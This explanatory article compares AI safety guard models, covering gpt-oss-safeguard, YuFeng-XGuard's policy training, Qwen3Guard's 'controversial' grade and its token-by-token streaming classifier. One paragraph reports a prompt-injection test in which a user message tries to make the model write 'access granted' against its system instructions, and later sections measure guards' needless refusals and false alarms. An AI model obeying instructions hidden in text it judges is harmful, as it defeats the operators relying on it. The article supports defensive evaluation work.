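OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to apply policies supplied by the operator, and released it in October 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, describes the approach as "bring your own policy". Given a policy and a text, the model reasons in writing about how the rules apply and then gives its label. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, and fits on a single H100 graphics processor. The smaller version has 21 billion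 parameters and uses 3.6 billion for each token.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which the model applied several policies to each text at once. An answer counted as correct only if the verdict was right for every policy.

| Model | Texts with every verdict correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
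| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

The special training helped, since both versions beat the ordinary gpt-oss models by more than 11 points. The low absolute scores are compatible with fairly high accuracy on each policy. If there were five policies per text and errors were independent, a model that got each verdict right 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time. An operator who enforces several rules at once can still expect frequent mistakes on difficult texts.

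OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. gpt-oss-safeguard can also be slow and expensive to run. On its own platform, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its Safety Reasoner should examine. Sometimes it also runs the Safety Reasoner in the background while the user continues, and intervenes if the content is classified as unsafe.

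The written reasoning helps an operator see why the model reached a verdict, but it can include invented material, including rules missing from the policy. A model trained to follow written instructions might also obey instructions hidden in the text it is judging. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user message tried to make the model write "access granted" against its system instructions. The 20b version scored 0.51 out of 1 for resisting, below the 0.64 of ordinary gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI ran this test with the model as a chatbot, a use it advises against, so the result is only indirect evidence about moderation, but it is a good reason to test a guard with hostile text before using it.

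### YuFeng-XGuard's 28 categories

Alibaba's second open guard family has a built-in list of harm categories and also allows changes at run time. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from the group Alibaba AAIG, presents an 8B and a 0.6B model, both with the Qwen3 architecture. The developers trained the 0.6B model to imitate the 8B model but left out the run-time policy training, so only the 8B model accepts new rules.

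The built-in categories come from S-Eval, a safety benchmark with 9 broad risk dimensions and 28 categories:

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Crimes and illegal activities | Pornographic Contraband, Drug Crimes, Dangerous Weapons, Property Infringement, Economic Crimes |
| Hate speech | Abusive Curses, Defamation, Threats and Intimidation, Cyberbullying |
| Physical and mental health | Physical Health, Mental Health |
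| Ethics and morality | Social Ethics, Science Ethics |
| Data privacy | Personal Privacy, Commercial Secret |
| Cybersecurity | Access Control, Malicious Code, Hacker Attack, Physical Security |
| Extremism | Violent Terrorist Activities, Social Disruption, Extremist Ideological Trends |
| Inappropriate suggestions | Finance, Medicine, Law |
| Risks involving minors | Corruption of Minors, Minor Abuse and Exploitation, Minor Delinquency |

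The developers say they wanted an established, open taxonomy because a new proprietary one could introduce its own biases. But S-Eval isn't an outside standard, since five of YuFeng-XGuard's nine core contributors also helped create it.

The list of 28 categories separates harms that Qwen3Guard groups together, such as insults and extremism, and gives crimes against children their own category. Two of its categories cover medical advice. "Medicine" is for diagnosis and treatment advice from someone without qualifications, and "Physical Health" includes unsafe, unverified medical advice. The other two hard cases don't fit naturally, because the list has no category for false information about voting or for copyright, so it lacks a place for song lyrics, which the list of nine covers.

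### A verdict in one token

YuFeng-XGuard gives each category a short code, such as "dw" for Dangerous Weapons and "sec" for safe. The first token it writes is the code of the category it considers most likely, and the probability of that token serves as a confidence score. The operator sets a threshold for each category:

- unsafe, if the confidence in the predicted category is at or above that category's threshold
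- safe, otherwise

In their experiments, the developers used a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses. A prediction of "Medicine" with a confidence of 0.6 would label a prompt unsafe but a response safe. Setting thresholds by category gives finer control than Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes, because a bank could lower the threshold for Finance alone.

Overlapping categories can cause problems here because the model picks only one. Suppose it gives dangerous medical advice a probability of 0.45 for Medicine, 0.45 for Physical Health and 0.10 for safe. The total probability of harm is 0.90, but neither category reaches 0.5, so the rule passes the text. Probability does get divided in practice: in one of the developers' examples, the model chose "safe" with a confidence of only 0.45, which presumably left more than half the probability with harmful categories. Adding up the probabilities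 of all the harmful categories would avoid the problem, though the operator would have to write that rule.

In normal use, YuFeng-XGuard gives its verdict first, then adds an explanation if the operator lets it continue. Its developers call the model "reasoning-centric", but an explanation that comes after the verdict can't have influenced it. They also tried the reverse order on a version trained on 2 million samples. Explaining first lowered the F1 score in all eight groups of tests, for example from 80.6 to 78.3 on responses.

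Reinforcement learning mostly fixed this. The developers rewarded the model with 0.5 points for a correct safety verdict and another 0.5 for the correct category. For responses that put the explanation before the verdict, this training raised the model's score on multilingual prompts from 74.2 to 79.3. The developers left it out of the released model because it helped little when the verdict came first, which is the faster order.

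The explanations are therefore best treated as plausible justifications for a human reviewer to check. In one published example, the policy banned intimate descriptions of a body part that used more than three adjectives. The model flagged a sentence about fingers on a collarbone and explained that the sentence described the collarbone with four adjectives, but then listed five, three of which described the fingers.

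### Training on changing rules

YuFeng-XGuard's main training set has 2.8 million samples, more than twice as many as Qwen3Guard-Gen's. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because YuFeng-XGuard's developers wrote each sample in several instruction formats and counted each version.

The developers started with public safety data, mainly from S-Eval. Where a prompt had no response, they generated one with Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, including versions with the safety training removed. One large language model then labelled each sample and explained its label, and a stronger one checked the work. The developers removed some of the samples whose new label contradicted the original, to make the labelling standard more consistent.

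That data teaches the built-in categories. To teach the model to follow changing rules, the developers needed examples in which the same kind of text gets a different verdict under a different policy. They produced these in three stages:

1. A teacher model, such as Qwen3-32B, receives a text with its original label and writes new rules. A rule can add a category, widen an existing one or narrow it. The instructions ask for some rules that reverse the original verdict and others that leave it unchanged.
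2. The teacher receives the text and the new rules again, without the original answer, and writes a fresh verdict and explanation. This prevents it from inventing a justification for a badly written rule.
3. A separate model checks whether the verdict follows from the rules, and the developers discard the sample if it doesn't.

Rules that leave the verdict unchanged are as important in training as rules that reverse it. If every new rule had changed the verdict, the model could have learned to change its verdict whenever it saw a new rule.

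The operator adds rules to a section of the prompt called "Dynamic Policy". To change a category, the operator gives its code and the new criteria. One of the developers' examples restricts "Medicine" to texts that encourage people to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels. A new category needs a name, a definition and a single-letter code, so that the verdict still fits in one token. SingGuard, from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, completely replaces its default categories with the operator's policy and can judge images as well as text, according to inclusionAI's *SingGuard* model card.

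The developers built two tests for this feature. In one, the model had to enforce new rules for an online marketplace. In the other, it had to follow wider or narrower definitions of existing categories.

| F1 score | New marketplace rules | Changed definitions |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 91 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 77 | 67 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 49 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 92 | 71 |
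| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 95 | 77 |

YuFeng-XGuard's result on new rules is impressive because it nearly matches Qwen3-8B with reasoning but doesn't have to write out any reasoning first. It had 99% precision but missed 16% of the violations.

Changed definitions were much harder. YuFeng-XGuard's precision fell to 65%, so about a third of the items it flagged complied with the altered policy. If half of the test items were violations, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 score of about 67, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. YuFeng-XGuard scored higher than that, but not by much. Teaching a guard model a new rule seems considerably easier than making it apply an old one differently, which is a reason to be careful about editing Llama Guard's definitions too.

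### YuFeng-XGuard against Qwen3Guard

YuFeng-XGuard's developers also compared it with Qwen3Guard-Gen on existing test sets. These are the average F1 scores of the 8B models:

| Tests | YuFeng-XGuard | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 82.8 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| General responses | 85.7 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Multilingual prompts | 83.9 | 85.7 | 65.8 |
| Multilingual responses | 83.8 | 78.5 | 82.6 |
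| Attack prompts | 97.6 | 93.7 | 78.6 |
| Attack responses | 82.3 | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| Safe-completion prompts | 93.7 | 79.9 | 38.0 |
| Safe-completion responses | 80.8 | 66.3 | 38.1 |

The safe-completion tests measure whether a guard lets constructive answers through instead of blocking everything on a sensitive topic.

YuFeng-XGuard leads in seven of the eight rows, but S-Eval contributes to six of them and is the only source for the attack-response row and both safe-completion rows. S-Eval also supplied YuFeng-XGuard's categories and much of its training data. Even if no test items appeared in training, YuFeng-XGuard had learned the standard used to label them, unlike Qwen3Guard.

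Excluding S-Eval changes the ranking on general responses. Qwen3Guard in loose mode then leads with an average of 85.9 on the remaining six sets, followed by YuFeng-XGuard at 84.9 and Qwen3Guard in strict mode at 84.4. On general prompts, YuFeng-XGuard still leads with 81.7, against 78.7 for Qwen3Guard in loose mode and 76.7 in strict mode. Most of that lead comes from one benchmark for needless refusals, where YuFeng-XGuard scored 41.9 and Qwen3Guard at most 21.5. Excluding that benchmark too reduces YuFeng-XGuard's lead over loose mode to 0.8 points.

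Fewer false alarms would help users, so that benchmark shouldn't be dismissed. But the two 8B models are about equally accurate in general. The case for YuFeng-XGuard is stronger at 0.6B, where it averages 81.5 on general prompts without S-Eval, about five points above Qwen3Guard's 0.6B model in its better mode.

### Choosing between a fixed list and a run-time policy

A fixed list is easier to deploy because the instructions are short and the same for every request, and published test scores apply to the model as the operator will run it. Once the operator changes the policy, those scores no longer apply. Someone has to collect examples that the new rule should and shouldn't catch, and retest the model on them after each edit.

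A run-time policy also makes the operator responsible for the definitions, and good definitions are hard to write. In another of the developers' examples, a marketplace policy banned a long list of goods, including hunting tools, and YuFeng-XGuard flagged a request for marketing ideas for a mousetrap that could also catch weasels. That reading of the rule is defensible, but a marketplace probably would not want it. *YuFeng-XGuard* acknowledges that the model may struggle with ambiguous or contradictory rules. A fixed category can be just as vague, as "Unethical Acts" is, but its developer has at least settled the borderline cases through thousands of labelled examples.

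A fixed list is usually enough for common harms such as weapons, self-harm and hate speech, and Qwen3Guard is a reasonable choice if its nine categories match the operator's needs. A policy supplied at run time is more useful for topics the list doesn't cover, such as medical advice or a marketplace's banned goods. An operator can combine the two by running a fast guard with a fixed list on every message and a model that applies a written policy only on topics that need special rules. If a harm is frequent and missing it has serious consequences, OpenAI's experience suggests that it may be worth collecting labelled examples and training a dedicated classifier.

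## The "controversial" grade

Operators can't add categories to Qwen3Guard's list, but they can adjust how strictly they apply it by deciding how to handle content graded "controversial," the middle grade. The Qwen team meant this grade to mark content that different services would treat differently. But the training labels mark content on which two of the team's models disagreed, which isn't always the same content.

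### What the three grades mean

The safety policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives each grade one sentence:

- **Unsafe:** content that would count as harmful in most situations.
- **Controversial:** content that may or may not be harmful depending on the context, or that different applications might judge differently.
- **Safe:** content that would count as harmless in most situations.

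The template that surrounds every conversation defines the middle grade differently. A controversial prompt has no explicitly prohibited content, but someone could misread, misuse or exploit it to get unsafe content. A controversial response isn't explicitly harmful but could be risky or offensive in another context or to another audience.

The policy defines "controversial" by disagreement between applications, while the template defines it mostly by possible misuse. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix fits the template's definition because a malicious reader could exploit the answer, but hardly any service would want to block the question. As with the harm categories, how the model treats such a case depends on its training labels.

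The team also calls the grades "severity levels". That is misleading, because neither definition of "controversial" mentions how serious the harm would be.

### Confidence, severity and disagreement

A guard model has low confidence when it can't tell which verdict is right, often because it lacks a fact. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave their annotators an example in *ShieldLM*, a paper on a guard model for Chinese and English. A user asked for the home address of a member of the US Congress, and a chatbot supplied a street address with a suite number. The example is labelled "unsafe", but the suite number suggests a public office, which would make the answer harmless. Looking up the address would settle the matter. Controversial cases depend on each service's rules rather than on missing facts, so a guard can label something controversial with high confidence.

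Severity measures how much harm the content could do. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) grades responses from 0 (safe) to 4. Its example is a question about building a bomb, with answers that range from a refusal, through a discussion of why bombs are illegal, a general outline of the process and detailed instructions, to a guide with links to suppliers and encouragement to use it. The general outline is only moderately severe on this scale, but most services would block it, so it isn't controversial.

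Low severity and controversy overlap. Yin and colleagues left level 1 responses out of the data for their safe-or-unsafe classifier because including them lowered its scores on other benchmarks. They suspect that other policies count such responses as safe.

Annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because their instructions were vague. They may also agree while applying a standard that another group would reject. *ToxicChat* (2023), a collection of real prompts to a chatbot, reports that the researchers who labelled it agreed 96% of the time, but their labels are much more permissive than those of some other test sets. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 responses on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human label and judged 42% of them controversial, so more than half of the disagreements had some other cause.

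Three published examples help to separate these ideas:

- **A moral dilemma.** A user asks whether a chatbot would kill one person to save five, and it answers "Yes". The text is perfectly clear, so a guard has no reason for low confidence about what it means. Zhang and colleagues label it controversial because one reasonable rule allows an answer to a moral dilemma and another requires the chatbot to decline.
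- **A list of bad words.** A user asks for all the bad words, and the chatbot lists only general terms such as "curses" and "profanities". The severity is minimal, but Zhang and colleagues still call this controversial, since a strict rule would require the chatbot to object to the request.
- **A president's statement.** A user asks a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, a study of guard models for Taiwan, label the prompt safe because such discussion is ordinary there. Qwen3Guard flags it when controversial content counts as unsafe. Taiwanese annotators could agree unanimously here, and the conflict would appear only when somebody compared their labels with a stricter policy.

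### How the team made the labels

Controversial examples were scarce in both the human-labelled and the synthetic data. The team therefore derived the grade from the safe and unsafe labels it already had, using an effect it had noticed in early experiments. Changing the ratio of safe to unsafe training samples changed how much borderline content a model would tolerate. The procedure had four steps:

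1. The team split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. On half A, it trained two models, one with a larger share of safe samples and one with a larger share of unsafe samples. This made one model stricter than the other.
3. Both models labelled half B. If they agreed, the item received their shared label. If one chose "safe" and the other "unsafe", the item became controversial.
4. The team then trained two models on half B and used them to label half A in the same way.

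Labelling the half a model was not trained on matters because the model partly memorizes its training labels and might repeat them even for borderline items.

A simple formula shows why the ratio has this effect. Let L be how many times more likely a text is to occur among unsafe samples than among safe ones. For an ideal classifier:

odds that the text is unsafe = L × (number of unsafe samples / number of safe samples)

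The classifier flags a text when these odds exceed 1, which means L above 1 if it was trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe samples. Doubling the safe samples raises the cutoff to 2, and doubling the unsafe samples instead lowers it to 0.5. Models trained on these two unequal sets disagree when L is between 0.5 and 2. A classifier trained on equal numbers would give those texts a 33% to 67% chance of being unsafe.

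Real models only approximate this, and the team doesn't give its final ratios. But the calculation suggests that the procedure mostly finds texts that an ordinary two-grade classifier would label with low confidence. Some of that uncertainty probably comes from differences in policy, because a classifier will have low confidence if its training sources label similar texts differently. It could equally come from rare slang or labelling mistakes.

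The team set the ratios according to how the models performed on the most conservative and the most permissive validation data, so the size of the controversial category has some basis in existing policies. But nobody judged item by item whether reasonable services would disagree, and the team reports no test of how often people would accept these labels. The grade shows where two models disagreed, which is only indirect evidence that people would disagree.

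### A contradiction in the report

The Qwen3Guard Technical Report contradicts itself about which model is the strict one. It first explains that doubling the share of safe samples made a model pass some borderline items it had previously flagged. It then describes training the strict model on extra safe samples and the loose model on extra unsafe ones, which should make the strict model the more permissive of the two. The caption to the diagram of the process mentions only "reweighted samples", which doesn't resolve the contradiction.

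The first statement is almost certainly the correct one. It agrees with the formula above, and Chu and colleagues found the same effect when they trained two versions of a guard on different mixes of Taiwanese prompts. When 7% of the training prompts were unsafe, the guard flagged 0.2% of harmless test prompts, compared with 0.9% when half were unsafe. The 7% version also caught slightly fewer harmful prompts, 94.0% compared with 96.2%. The training sets also differed in size, which may account for some of the difference.

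The team most likely swapped the two names when describing the procedure. If so, the mistake doesn't affect Qwen3Guard's labels, because the models conflict on the same items whichever one is called strict. But it could mislead a developer who followed the written procedure to make a guard stricter, since adding safe samples would make it looser.

### Strict and loose mode

Strict mode counts controversial content, the middle grade, as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The model's verdict is the same in both modes. The operator's software applies the mode afterward, so switching requires neither retraining nor running the model again. Alibaba Cloud presents this as a way to adjust strictness on demand.

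Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, plus the controversial items. Switching to strict mode can therefore raise recall and the false positive rate but never lower them. The F1 score can rise or fall, depending on how many of the additional items are labeled harmful in the test set.

Chu and colleagues tested the 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict and loose modes on 665 Taiwanese prompts, a fifth of them harmful. Strict mode had a better F1 score but flagged 3.9% of the harmless prompts, about three times as many as loose mode. At those rates, a service with 10,000 harmless messages a day would get about 390 false alarms in strict mode, compared with 130 in loose mode. The right choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and blocking a customer's message does more harm than leaving one sample out of a large training set.

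An operator can use different modes in different situations. The verdict also names a category, so the software could be strict about self-harm and loose about copyright. It could also send controversial messages to a human reviewer, or let a controversial prompt through and apply strict mode to the response.

### Does the extra grade improve accuracy?

The team tested the grade by comparing two 4B models, one trained with it and one without. Both comparisons below use the version from before label distillation, so the scores differ slightly from those of the released model. These are the F1 scores on prompts:

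| Test set | Without the grade | With it, strict mode | With it, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

Choosing the better mode for each test set produces large gains on three of the seven: almost 10 points on ToxicChat, 10 on OpenAI's set and nearly 5 on Aegis. But an operator who kept to one mode would do no better on average than with the two-grade model. The grade's benefit on prompts comes from matching the mode to the test set, which is also how the team calculates its headline averages.

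The choice of mode matters less for responses. The average over seven sets is 82.2 without the grade, 83.1 in strict mode and 81.1 in loose mode. Much of the strict-mode gain comes from the team's own set of reasoning traces, where the score rose from 77.1 without the grade to 82.5 in strict mode and 78.3 in loose mode. Moving the line between safe and unsafe wouldn't normally raise the score in both directions, so the relabelling probably also corrected some errors in the training data.

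The better of the two modes beats the two-grade model on nine of the 14 tests, ties on two and loses on three. This supports the team's claim that the grade helps on most data sets, but only if the operator already knows which mode to use.

### Why ToxicChat and Aegis favour opposite modes

The team attributes the difference to the benchmarks' labelling policies. Under Aegis's strict rules, many prompts that Qwen3Guard grades "controversial" count as harmful. ToxicChat and OpenAI's set are more permissive and count many such prompts as harmless.

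F1 also depends on the share of harmful prompts, which could produce such a reversal by itself. In ToxicChat, only 7.2% of the prompts are toxic, because its researchers wanted to preserve the distribution they found in real conversations. Suppose a guard in loose mode catches 80% of harmful prompts and flags 2% of harmless ones, while in strict mode it catches 90% and flags 6%. Its F1 scores would be:

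| Share of harmful prompts | Loose mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | 77.8 | 67.3 |
| 50% | 87.9 | 91.8 |

The labelling policy is the same in both rows, but the better mode changes because false alarms weigh more when harmful prompts are rare. Loose mode would therefore tend to do better on ToxicChat even if the dataset used the same labelling rules as Aegis.

Differences in policy still seem to explain a good part of the Aegis result. If nearly everything loose mode flagged there was harmful, its F1 score of 75.3 means it caught only about 60% of the harmful prompts. Strict mode's score of 90.9 suggests that the model had graded many of the missed prompts controversial. Aegis applies a stricter standard to those prompts than Qwen3Guard's loose mode does. Separate recall and false positive rates for each mode would show how much each cause contributes.

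The mode with the better F1 score on a public benchmark may therefore be the wrong one for a live service. Harmful messages are usually much rarer in live traffic, so the benchmark can understate the share of strict mode's flags that are false alarms.

### Other ways to handle different standards

The Qwen team cites *ShieldGemma* as another answer to inconsistent policies. Its operator can choose any cutoff on a probability score, which gives finer control than Qwen3Guard's two modes. The approaches are still similar, because training a strict and a loose model amounts to placing two thresholds on the same underlying judgement.

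A threshold works on the model's confidence, which is a poor guide to severity. Yin and colleagues measured the probability guard models gave to the word "unsafe" for harmful responses of different severity. Llama Guard 3 averaged above 0.9 at every level, so raising its threshold wouldn't reliably pass mild content while blocking serious content. Each of the 279 queries had several responses, and for 56 queries the order of Llama Guard 3's probabilities didn't match the order of severity. Their own model had 80 mismatches. They didn't run this analysis on ShieldGemma.

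*FlexGuard* (2026) also reports that existing guards lose considerable accuracy when the required strictness changes, even with tuned thresholds. It proposes a model trained to score risk from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more severe content. The operator then sets a cutoff.

ShieldLM had a "controversial" label before Qwen3Guard. Human annotators decided which responses were controversial. For each one, they wrote a strict rule under which it would be unsafe and a loose rule under which it would be safe. Zhang and colleagues then trained the model to give the verdict that matched whichever rule it received. The Qwen team wrongly describes ShieldLM's label as the product of "rule-based heuristics".

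The ShieldLM paper also sorts the disputes into seven types, including political topics and public figures, unverified advice, moral and legal questions, ambiguous wording, and failure to object to an inappropriate request. An operator can set a strict rule for unverified advice and a loose one for moral questions, which is more precise than one grade for all disputes. In tests, ShieldLM followed loose rules 88.6% of the time and strict rules 93.4% of the time. GPT-4 did about as well with loose rules but followed strict ones only 50.0% of the time.

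Zhang and colleagues also showed how much the choice of rules can matter. They collected one chatbot's answers to 420 hostile prompts. Human judges rated 90.2% of the answers safe under a loose set of rules, but only 74.3% of the same answers under a strict set.

The drawback of ShieldLM's approach is the cost of human labelling. Its data set has 14,387 labelled responses, about one-eightieth the number of samples used for Qwen3Guard-Gen, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to scale. The Qwen team's automatic procedure avoids that cost but can't show what any particular dispute is about.

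**Severity levels.** BingoGuard's developers wrote separate criteria for each level in 11 harmful topics. The criteria include whether a response discusses a harmful act or gives instructions for it, and whether it targets one person or a whole group. An operator could allow level 1 discussion of weapons but block instructions from level 2 upwards. Llama Guard 3, which has only two grades, flagged 10% of level 1 responses and 46% of level 2, but about three-quarters of levels 3 and 4.

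People don't always agree on severity either. In a sample of 200 responses, the annotators' agreement was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. BingoGuard averaged an F1 score of 78.4 when assigning levels, compared with 54.3 for GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt. Severity levels are therefore usable, and they suit an operator who wants to allow discussion of a dangerous subject but not instructions. They are less useful for the moral dilemma, where the dispute isn't about how much harm the answer does.

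### Who should decide the controversial cases?

Chu and colleagues object that Qwen3Guard's middle grade doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what to do with controversial content. Operators who install a guard to make that decision may still have to make it themselves.

One argument for leaving the decision to the operator is that only the operator knows the setting. A question about the fatal dose of a common painkiller may be routine on a service for nurses and alarming in a game for ten-year-olds. Alibaba can't know which of these its model is protecting, so any fixed answer would be wrong for some services. With a two-grade guard, the developer has already made this choice, and the operator may not notice.

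This reply justifies having a middle grade, but the operator needs more information to use it well. The dilemma, the list of bad words and the president's statement could all receive the same grade, and the operator couldn't tell why from the verdict. The category distinguishes them only if they fall into different categories. The Qwen team acknowledges that the model has no way to adapt to local policies or the user's region.

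Chu and colleagues instead trained local decisions into the guard. Their annotators labelled sensitive prompts safe if a chat model could reasonably handle them without a filter. After further training on 16,267 prompts labelled this way, Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 score of 96.5 on the Taiwanese test, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. The test favours this model because the test and training prompts came from the same collection and were labelled by the same rules. But a version trained on only 1,078 prompts still scored 95.6, with a false positive rate of 1.7%, so local training may not need a large data set.

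An operator who doesn't want to train a model can start by reading a few hundred messages from its own traffic that were graded controversial, sorted by category. If most of the messages in a category are harmless, loose mode makes sense there. If a category mixes messages the operator wants with messages it must block, neither mode will separate them, so they need a human reviewer or a second guard with written rules.

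## How Qwen3Guard-Stream judges a response token by token

A guard model that needs the full response can't flag harmful text until the chat service has finished streaming it. At 40 tokens per second, a 1,024-token response takes about 26 seconds, so a user would have most of that time to read a harmful third sentence. Qwen3Guard-Stream shortens this delay by classifying each token as it arrives.

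The operator's software sends the prompt to the chat model and the guard at the same time. The guard grades the prompt, and the software decides whether the conversation should continue. If so, the software passes each new token of the answer to the guard. The guard returns a grade and a harm category for each token, so the software can stop the answer partway.

### Two classification heads

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next token. The hidden state reflects only that token and the ones before it. The Qwen team attached two small classifiers, called heads, to the hidden state in the last layer of a pre-trained Qwen3 model. One head grades the prompt and the other grades each token of the response. Because the heads output probabilities, the guard doesn't have to write its verdict as text.

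With h as the last hidden state, the two heads compute the following:

| Step | Prompt head | Response head |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the input | x_q = LayerNorm(W_q-pre h) | x_r = LayerNorm(W_r-pre h) |
| Grade | y_q-risk = Softmax(W_q-risk x_q) | y_r-risk = Softmax(W_r-risk x_r) |
| Category | y_q-cat = Softmax(W_q-cat x_q) | y_r-cat = Softmax(W_r-cat x_r) |

Each W is a table of weights that the model learns in training. LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range, and Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The grade is safe, controversial or unsafe, as in Qwen3Guard-Gen.

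The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* prints the last formula differently, giving the response category as Softmax(W_q-cat x_q), which repeats the prompt's formula. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the report lists W_r-cat among the learned weights but never uses it. The printed formula would also assign categories to responses using a classifier trained only on prompts.

### The training loss

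Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The team used cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

For prompts (q) and responses (r), the losses are:

- L_q = L_q-risk + L_q-cat
- L_r = (1/T) × the sum, over tokens t = 1 to T, of (L_r-risk at t + L_r-cat at t)

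The team calculated the prompt loss, L_q, only at the marker that ends the user's message, where the model has read the whole prompt. The response loss, L_r, is an average over all T tokens, so a long response counts no more than a short one. The category terms apply only where the correct grade is unsafe or controversial, because safe text has no harm category. The total loss for a training sample combines L_q and L_r.

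### Turning response labels into token labels

The response loss needs a correct label for every token, but the team's training data had only one label for each response. Marking tokens by hand would have been slow, and people often disagree about exactly where a response becomes harmful. The team therefore worked out the labels automatically, in four steps:

1. Take an unsafe or controversial response and cut it off after a given token, leaving a prefix.
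2. Have several language models continue the prefix many times, and have Qwen3Guard-Gen grade each completed response. The prefix passes this test if at least 85% of the completed responses are unsafe or controversial.
3. Show the prefix alone to a second model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, and ask whether the text is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next.
4. Find the first token whose prefix meets both conditions. That token and all later ones get the response's original label, and all earlier ones count as safe.

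The report doesn't say how many continuations the team used. With 20, a prefix would need 17 flagged continuations to reach 85%. This made-up example shows how the labels for an unsafe response might come out:

| Prefix ends at | Flagged continuations | Second model's verdict | Label of that token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 10 | 9 of 20 (45%) | Not needed | Safe |
| Token 25 | 18 of 20 (90%) | Safe | Safe |
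| Token 31 | 17 of 20 (85%) | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Token 40 | Not needed | Not needed | Unsafe |

The team added the second model for cases like token 25. If the user asks for something dangerous and the answer begins "Sure, here are the steps", most continuations will be harmful, but the answer contains nothing harmful yet. Without the second model, the guard might learn to flag such harmless openings.

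The procedure takes a lot of compute. Testing every prefix of a 200-token response with 20 continuations each would require 4,000 continuations. The procedure also passes on errors from Qwen3Guard-Gen and the Qwen model that checks the prefixes. The team chose the 85% threshold because it agreed well with human annotations in a pilot, but doesn't report the level of agreement.

### Two flagged tokens in a row

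A token-level guard can make a mistake at any of the hundreds of tokens in a long answer. The team therefore counts a response as unsafe or controversial only when two consecutive tokens receive one of those grades, and takes the category from the second token.

Suppose the guard wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false flag in a 500-token answer is 39%, but the chance of two in a row is about 0.05%. In practice the benefit is smaller, because neighbouring tokens have nearly the same context, so a mistake on one token often repeats on the next. The rule is still worth having because it delays detection by only one token.

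### How quickly it detects harm

To measure detection speed, the team had annotators mark the first sentence that made each response unsafe or controversial. In one response about carbon monoxide poisoning, the first sentence explains what produces the gas and the second gives ways to poison oneself, so the annotators marked the second. The team discarded cases where annotators disagreed, leaving 813 ordinary responses and 569 with reasoning traces.

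In about 86% of the ordinary responses, the guard's first flag fell within the marked sentence. But *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the marked sentence comes first in 91% of these responses. A guard that flagged every response immediately would therefore score higher. The test also contains no harmless responses, so it can't measure false alarms.

Kavumba and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-Stream on the same 813 responses and counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. These are the results in strict mode:

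| Size | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

Late flags are rare, so when the guard fails on this test, it usually misses the harm altogether. The 4B model does slightly better than the 8B.

Harm is harder to detect in reasoning traces. The guard detected it within 128 tokens in 66.8% of the 569 samples, which the team calls near real-time detection. But 128 tokens is roughly a paragraph, and in the other third of samples the guard took longer or missed the harm. This matters less if the service hides the model's reasoning and shows only the final answer.

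There is also some evidence that the guard reacts too early. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the first explicitly harmful token in 300 responses. They found that the 8B model tended to flag responses before that token, which they attribute to the model reacting to keywords. How often the guard stops harmless responses matters more, because stopping a harmful one a little early does no damage.

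### The cost of checking again and again

Suppose an operator used Qwen3Guard-Gen instead, checking a 1,024-token answer after every 32 tokens and rereading everything each time. The guard would make 32 checks and read:

32 × (1 + 2 + ... + 32) = 32 × 528 = 16,896 tokens

Qwen3Guard-Stream reads each of the 1,024 tokens once, so repeated checking with Qwen3Guard-Gen reads 16.5 times as many tokens. For an answer twice as long, the factor is 32.5. These figures exclude the prompt, the moderation instructions and the verdicts that Qwen3Guard-Gen writes.

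The Qwen team timed both methods with 32-token steps. Qwen3Guard-Stream's time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, while Qwen3Guard-Gen's grew much faster. Serving software can narrow the gap by saving earlier computation, so each check processes only the new text. Even then, Qwen3Guard-Gen has to read the part of its instructions that follows the conversation and write a new verdict every time.

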